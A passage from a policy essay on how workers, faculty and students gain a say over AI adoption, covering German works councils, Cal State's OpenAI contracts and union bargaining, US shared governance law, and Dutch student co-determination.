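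Some people on the employees' side also think the act is out of date. Kuttner (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, a presentation to works councils, complains that the act is entirely backward-looking. He wants the law to require a demonstration, a proof of concept and a pilot before any full roll-out. Employers would also have to disclose the effects on jobs and spend part of the productivity gains on training. IG Metall, which employs 2,500 people, followed a similar sequence with its own staff. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, staff first tested AI in a protected setting, and the union then drew on what they had learned to write binding agreements that rule out some uses. A pilot gives the council better evidence, as long as management can still cancel the project afterwards.

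### What other countries would need

A country that copied only the consent right would probably be disappointed. German councils can use it because the same act gives them information, expert help and protection from dismissal. The act also provides for a neutral board to resolve deadlocks. Without one, either the council would have an absolute veto or management would act alone whenever talks failed. The board depends on labour courts that can appoint a chair quickly and stop an employer that ignores the procedure.

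The United States would have to change federal law to allow councils like Germany's, whose costs the employer must pay. To prevent sham unions, the National Labor Relations Act bars employers from financing or controlling bodies that negotiate with them on employees' behalf. Without industry-wide pay agreements, an American council might also use a veto over software to bargain for higher wages.

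Small workplaces would need outside help. A council of three people can't study AI for eight months, even if it can hire an expert. Model agreements reduce the work, and HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), paid for with German public money, provides one with a commentary. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, notes that in multinational companies the managers in charge of a global AI project often work abroad and don't know the German rules, so the people negotiating with the council may be unable to change the product.

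*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, by Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady, compares call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. The German works council could rely on its own legal rights, while the Norwegian union had to turn to the data protection authority to get management to negotiate again. In *Collective Voice Helps Ensure That AI Is Deployed Properly At Work*, the researchers say the Norwegian route seems less efficient, but Norway's data protection laws cover all workers, while many Germans have a weak council or no collective agreement. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, Klengel (2026) says he thinks German councils are doing their best but will eventually need standards that apply beyond a single company.

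Even within Germany, the act doesn't cover public agencies or state universities. Their employees elect staff councils under separate laws, and Zöllner notes that the federal law has no special rules on AI. Some observers want legislators to add them, but he questions whether their absence leaves public employees with weaker rights. A university's staff council also doesn't represent the students whose work an AI system may grade.

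## Faculty and student voice in universities

American universities have no works councils, and only some have faculty unions. Most rely on shared governance, in which an elected faculty senate decides some matters and advises on others. Students may have a few seats on committees or a governing board. These arrangements long predate AI and work badly for a purchase that affects every course.

### Why AI contracts fall between senate and administration

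The *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities* (1966) is the usual guide to who decides what in a university. The American Association of University Professors wrote it with the American Council on Education and the Association of Governing Boards. It gives the faculty "primary responsibility" for the curriculum, teaching methods, research and faculty appointments. A president or board should overrule the faculty on these only in exceptional circumstances, and should explain why. Presidents and boards keep control of money and business affairs, although the faculty should have a voice in setting budget priorities. The statement binds a university only where bylaws or a contract adopt its terms, because it isn't law.

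A chatbot contract is both a purchasing decision and an academic one. A purchasing office sees it as a software licence, much like email, while a history professor sees it as the reason she can no longer set a take-home essay. Her faculty senate may be able to decide whether students can use AI in first-year writing courses but have no right to see the contract that gives every first-year student a chatbot. Library subscriptions raise a similar problem, and many universities have a faculty library committee to deal with it. Few had a comparable committee for software when ChatGPT appeared, because students could rarely use earlier software to write their assignments for them.

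A union doesn't necessarily give faculty a say where their senate has none. California law excludes course content from collective bargaining at public universities. At California State University, the senate therefore handles the curriculum and the union handles working conditions, and management can argue that buying a chatbot falls under neither.

### The Yeshiva decision and private universities

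Professors at most private universities have no union. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the full-time faculty of Yeshiva, a private university in New York, were managers. The National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect managers, so the university could refuse to bargain with the faculty's union. The majority pointed out that Yeshiva's professors decided which courses to offer, how to teach and grade, and which students to admit and graduate, much as a factory's managers choose the product, the terms of sale and the customers.

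Justice Brennan's dissent argued that administrators follow professors' advice because professors are experts, and that professors do not act for the administration when they give it. AI purchases support his view. A faculty can have complete control over grading and still learn about a systemwide chatbot from a press release, whereas managers would usually be told beforehand.

In a 2014 case about Pacific Lutheran University, the labour board narrowed the ruling. A university that claims its faculty are managers must now prove that they actually control decisions, or make recommendations that administrators almost always follow, in areas that include academic programmes, enrolment and finances. A president who signs AI contracts over the senate's objections therefore creates evidence that the faculty aren't managers. One contract wouldn't decide a case, though, and the board's new Republican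 majority could change the test.

The Yeshiva decision doesn't apply to public universities, where state law governs bargaining, or to most junior staff at private ones. Postdoctoral researchers at Brown have a contract that requires the university to notify their union of AI policies affecting working conditions and discuss them, but tenured professors in the same laboratories have no such contract.

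### Cal State's two contracts with OpenAI

Cal State, a public system, has a faculty union, a systemwide senate and a student association, but its first OpenAI contract surprised nearly everyone. Officials signed it in January 2025, and it came up at a trustees' meeting later that month. Most people learned of it in February, when the chancellor emailed faculty and staff about plans for an "AI-powered" university. Martha Lincoln and Martha Kenney, two San Francisco State professors who oppose the deal, write in AAUP's *Cal State’s War on Working-Class Education* that only two professors and one student had known of the plan, because they sat on an unpublicised committee.

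The university's account is different but compatible. In 2024, the chancellor's office set up a committee on generative AI that included students and faculty. Ed Clark, the chief information officer, says in Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* that the university based its evaluation of several companies, and its negotiations with them, on the committee's recommendations. So some faculty and students did influence the purchase. But if hardly anyone knew the committee existed, its members could not have gathered their colleagues' views.

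Faculty objected to the price as much as to the technology. Cal State paid $16.9 million for 18 months during a budget crisis, while San Francisco State was proposing to lay off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track professors. Lincoln and Kenney also argue that ChatGPT Edu is a general-purpose chatbot not designed for teaching, and that it makes cheating easier. They obtained an internal slide deck that described the partnership as a "huge branding opp". Cancelling the contract would not have saved many of those jobs for long, since the chancellor described the money as one-time funds. But the money could have paid for something else, and nobody outside the administration had a chance to suggest alternatives.

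In a Cal State survey of more than 94,000 students and employees, 52% of faculty said AI had affected teaching negatively, but 64% of all respondents said it had affected their experience positively. By April 2026, only 0.7% of students and 16% of faculty had completed the training that came with the tool.

Opponents of renewing Cal State's AI contract knew the deadline and organized before it. By 18 March 2026, more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed a petition against a new contract, according to Mills Rodrigo's *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (2026). *Artificial intelligence sees strong systemwide support*, in the University Times, reports that students and faculty protested at 11 campuses in late April. Cal State still renewed the contract in May, for three years and $39 million.

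By then the university could point to wider consultation. Its spokesperson told LAist that the AI committee and its three subcommittees had unanimously recommended renewal after an "ongoing and iterative process" (*CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*). The unanimity is a little surprising, since half the faculty thought AI was hurting their teaching. The members may have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues, or may have changed their minds after learning about the alternatives.

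On 20 October 2026, San Diego State students protested against the new OpenAI contract (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). Students elsewhere walked out the same day in a national protest against AI. The university could lawfully cancel the contract under its yearly option, but its students have no right to be heard before it decides.

### The case for buying centrally

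Cal State officials defend the contract mainly on grounds of equal access, price and preparation for work. Before 2025, some campuses and individuals paid for upgraded accounts while everyone else used the free version. A single contract ended that difference, and under the renewal students keep their accounts for up to a year after they graduate. But when almost no students complete the training, those who already know how to use a chatbot well probably benefit most from that access.

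Data protection is a better argument for a university-wide chatbot contract than faculty critics tend to acknowledge. People will use chatbots whether or not the university buys one, and a lecturer who pastes student essays into a personal account isn't covered by a university contract. By default, ChatGPT Edu doesn't use Cal State's data to train models, although users can choose to share theirs. But a central system puts more data in one place. In May 2026, a breach of Canvas, the course-management software, exposed student data on a very large scale, so a university needs good security terms as well as a single supplier.

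The prices support central purchasing, but not necessarily this contract. In the year to June 2026, Cal State paid $15 million for 500,000 accounts, or $30 each. The renewal costs about $19 for each of 675,000 accounts. But the system has about 533,000 students and employees, according to figures in KWINE's *The California State University system is renewing its contract with OpenAI* (2026), so the cost is closer to $24 for each current member, and more for each person who uses it. The university said no other supplier had offered a price nearly as low. The University of California's later agreement costs roughly $2 a person. Advanced models cost extra under that agreement, but a faculty or student committee that could see Cal State's contract would still have good reason to ask about the ninefold gap before the next cancellation date.

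A university can keep all of these advantages while involving faculty and students. It can negotiate one price for everyone and still let a senate committee read the draft contract in confidence. Time is sometimes too short for this, but not at a renewal, because the date has been known for 18 months.

### Bargaining at Cal State

The California Faculty Association (CFA) represents 29,000 professors, lecturers, librarians, counsellors and coaches. In October 2024, before the first contract, its delegates voted to seek an AI article in their next agreement. When Cal State announced its AI initiative, the union demanded talks about workload, data privacy and intellectual property, but the university refused.

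The union filed a charge in April 2025. The state's labour board issued a complaint against Cal State in January 2026, which means it found the charge strong enough to proceed but had not yet decided the case. Settlement talks failed in March, and a hearing began in June. According to CFA, an administrative law judge will propose a decision after the hearing, and either side may appeal it. The first contract will have ended long before there is a final decision on whether Cal State should have negotiated over the 2025 roll-out.

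The union did better at Sacramento State, where the campus had released custom chatbots that interpreted the union contract and did other work that faculty usually do. CFA's *Protecting our Jobs from AI!* reports that the campus settled after the labour board sided with the union. The campus agreed to give notice before deploying AI that affects faculty work, to let the union negotiate first, and to provide a list of every use of AI on campus. The list may be the most useful part, because a union can't ask to negotiate over a system it doesn't know about.

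Systemwide contract talks have gone slowly. The two sides' proposals from the summer of 2026 show where they disagree.

| Issue | Union, 29 June | Management, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | An article of the contract | A separate memorandum of "aspirational principles" that creates no new rights |
| Teaching a course | Only a human may be the instructor of record | The same |
| Other faculty work | No transfer to AI | No such promise |
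| Evaluation and monitoring | No AI for either | AI may assist but not decide employment actions alone |
| Refusing to use AI | No discipline, and no effect on personnel decisions, unless the job requires AI | Refusal "by itself" is no ground for discipline, with the same exception |
| New systems | Talks if developments in AI require new terms | Management may introduce them and will negotiate over foreseeable effects |

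The union's column comes from CFA's *Article X Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and management's column comes from CSU's *Memorandum of Understanding Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Both documents would set aside $2.5 million for training, and the chancellor or campus presidents would decide how to spend it.

The difference in legal form matters most, because a professor couldn't enforce a principle that management only aspires to consider "when practicable". The union's article would protect professors from some uses of AI, but it includes no right to see a contract before the university signs it. Cal State could accept the whole article and still renew with OpenAI without asking anyone.

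The union declared an impasse the day it received management's proposal. Mediation failed in September, and AI was still among the open issues when the dispute went to fact-finding, in which a panel with a neutral chair hears both sides, according to CFA's *Bargaining FAQs*. *Cal State faculty say strike begins February 1* (Farzan, 2026) reported on 4 December that around 97% had voted to authorise a strike if there is still no contract by 1 February. Pay and workload are also in dispute, so a strike could win strong AI terms, or the union could give them up in a settlement to gain on other issues. James Martel, a union board member at San Francisco State, has already said that AI ranks lower among the union's priorities than it should.

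### What SB 928 protects

The union also went to the legislature. SB 928 began as a statement of intent to protect Cal State employees from the "encroachment" of AI, but was narrowed to require that the instructor of record for a Cal State course be a qualified person and that a faculty employee be a person. The Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928 (Cervantes)* notes that employees may still use AI tools to help run the university and serve students. The Senate passed the bill 37–0, and it became law on 27 August 2026, according to CalMatters. California already had similar laws for its community colleges.

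In *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*, Zinshteyn (2026) found few examples of Cal State trying to substitute AI for faculty. Kevin Wehr, who leads the union's bargaining team, said he was worried about "closing the barn door" too late. That is a sensible reason to legislate early, and the lack of replacement so far also explains why nobody fought the bill. Management had accepted the rule about human instructors in its own proposal seven weeks before the law took its final form.

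The law therefore settles the point on which the two sides already agreed. It doesn't stop a campus from giving one professor AI grading tools and three times as many students. It also doesn't clearly cover an administrator's proposal, which the union fought, to recommend AI tools to students seeking mental health support when no counsellor was available. The chatbot would have done some of a counsellor's work without becoming a faculty employee. Only the union's wording on "other" faculty work covers that kind of substitution.

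### Terms that faculty elsewhere have sought or won

Eastern Illinois University has gone further on jobs. Its 2026 agreement with the faculty union rules out laying off union-represented staff, or cutting their hours of appointment, "as a direct result" of generative AI. The agreement also promises that AI will support employees' expertise, which is a much weaker commitment. The word "direct" limits the job protection, because a university that buys a tutoring system and lays off two lecturers a year later will probably blame enrolment, and the union would have to prove otherwise. The wording also allows the university to leave a post empty when someone retires.

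The American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026) collects such clauses in a toolkit for its branches. Its own model contract language covers job security, workload, training, intellectual property, shared governance of AI policy and a right to audit generative AI systems. Few of the contracts in the toolkit go that far. Oregon State's joint committee on generative AI has to meet only once a year, so the university could buy and roll out a chatbot between meetings. The clause at Heartland, a community college in Illinois, is more useful. Its committee can review proposed AI tools and make formal recommendations, and the college must share supplier contracts and information about data collection on request. This lets members give informed advice, though the college can still reject it.

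At Rutgers, the faculty union surveyed its members and presented management with a proposed contract article on technology in late April 2026. Britt Paris, who sits on the union's executive council and chairs the AAUP's national AI committee, describes the proposal in *Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026). The article would give members more say over the technology they use, limit surveillance and make the university more open about its systems. Management had not replied by 11 June. Paris hopes that several universities will adopt similar terms, which would help because a supplier is more likely to change its standard contract for a group of large customers than for one.

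Her other examples show why intellectual property appears in so many proposals. Faculty at Arizona State reported that a university AI application had taken their recorded lectures from Canvas without consent, mixed them with other course material, and sold the result to students. At the University of Colorado Boulder, faculty used public-records requests to read supplier contracts, and a petition then led administrators to delay an OpenAI rollout. The faculty had no contractual right to a delay, but they succeeded because they could read the terms. Professors at private universities usually can't make public-records requests.

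The AAUP's 2025 report emphasizes governance more than contracts, perhaps because so many of its members can't bargain collectively. It recommends elected oversight committees, better training, openness about which systems a university uses, and a right to opt out of them. Elected members would improve on a committee like Cal State's because their colleagues could replace them. Opting out would help professors less if they must still read essays that a chatbot wrote.

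The University of California Faculty Association makes the broadest claim, that AI is a matter for the Academic Senate. The association reasons that the faculty who use these tools should decide about them, and it trusts professors to decide more carefully than senior administrators would. The 1966 statement readily supports this claim for tools used in teaching, but the claim is much less convincing for a program that drafts letters in the finance office, or for a general licence that mostly covers people outside the Senate. By the association's reasoning, students should also have a part in the decision, because they use the tools too.

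### Students' seats, votes and petitions

Cal State's students outnumber its employees by more than seven to one, but labour law gives students no right to negotiate over a chatbot or a proctoring program. The 1966 Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities supports student participation but warns that students are inexperienced and soon leave.

The university did not consult the Cal State Student Association, which speaks for more than 470,000 students, about the first contract. Katie Karroum, one of the association's vice-presidents, learned of the deal from the press release. The association's president later got a seat on a board about AI and the workforce, alongside technology companies, but she says the board makes no final decisions about AI use. Arnstein would have called this placation. The student on the AI committee was better placed, since that committee met before the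 purchase, but one person can't report what students on 22 or 23 campuses think unless she is free to ask them.

Faculty representatives are a poor substitute for student representatives, because students and professors want different things. When student representatives from each campus met in October 2025, they complained that students accused by professors of using AI to cheat were treated unfairly. Students also want consistent rules. One student at the San Luis Obispo campus had a professor who required an AI note-taking app and another who regretted that students would use AI to write at all. Such differences arise because instructors can set their own policies, a freedom the faculty union wants to protect.

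Eastern Illinois shows how students' demands for rules on AI can conflict with faculty rights. Its faculty have a contract that protects their jobs from AI. In September 2026, its students started a petition complaining that nothing stops professors from using AI in place of proper course materials, and Palmer (2026), in *New in AI*, counted 529 signatures by early November. The Student Senate passed a resolution asking administrators to regulate faculty use. The administrators may ignore it, but if they act on it, they will have to respect whatever the union contract and academic freedom guarantee to professors.

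Students also protest about AI systems that have little to do with teaching. In *How to navigate AI adoption*, McLean (2026) describes how students and employees at Emory called for the removal of AI-powered surveillance cameras, and how Columbia students and faculty objected to an AI voice reading graduates' names. A faculty senate's authority over the curriculum would give it no special claim to decide either issue.

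A referendum would show what students in general want, which protests and committee seats can't. Under Cal State's fee policy, which could serve as a model, a campus normally holds an advisory student vote, or some other consultation, before it adds a compulsory fee. The policy doesn't cover a chatbot bought from the general budget, although the chatbot may affect students' education more than a new gym would. A vote on the OpenAI contract could easily go in the university's favour, given how many students use AI, and that result would answer the protesters better than a committee's unanimous recommendation. But few students vote in most campus elections, and a yes-or-no question can't address data terms or the treatment of people accused of cheating. An elected student association with access to the draft contract could address both.

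### Student rights in Dutch universities

The Netherlands gives students much stronger legal rights through co-determination. Under its Higher Education and Research Act, students elect half the members of a university council and staff elect the other half. The executive board needs the council's consent for the university's strategic plan, quality assurance system, student charter and, since 2015, the main points of its budget. If the council refuses, the board can take the dispute to a national committee, which can make a binding decision. Some universities instead have a works council for staff and a separate student council, which meet jointly on certain matters.

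The council can also make proposals, and the board must reply with reasons. Each degree programme has a committee, half of whose members are students, and parts of the programme's teaching and examination rules need the committee's consent. Students who are about to write a thesis could therefore review a rule about using AI in theses.

Even these rights don't clearly cover the purchase of an AI system. In 2020 the University of Amsterdam began using Proctorio, software that records students through their webcams during exams and flags suspicious behaviour. Two student councils and the student union ASVA sued, arguing among other things that the university needed student consent. The district court rejected their case that June, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021. German employees would very probably have had a right to withhold consent to such software, because German law explicitly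 covers monitoring devices. Dutch law lists plans, budgets and regulations instead, so a board can introduce new monitoring of students without changing any document that needs their consent.

A contract like Cal State's might not need a Dutch council's consent, for the same reason. It costs $13 million a year in a system that spends billions, so it would hardly count as a main point of the budget. The council would have a better chance of blocking the contract if the board presented the chatbot as part of a plan to become an "AI-powered" university, because the council could then refuse consent to the plan.

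American legislators copying the Dutch system would do well to also require consent for AI systems that grade, monitor or discipline students. They would also have to decide who pays for the council's work. Dutch universities give many student council members financial support, which makes it easier for students with jobs to stand for election. But student members often serve for a single year, so when a three-year contract comes up for renewal, the council also needs permanent staff who remember what the supplier promised.
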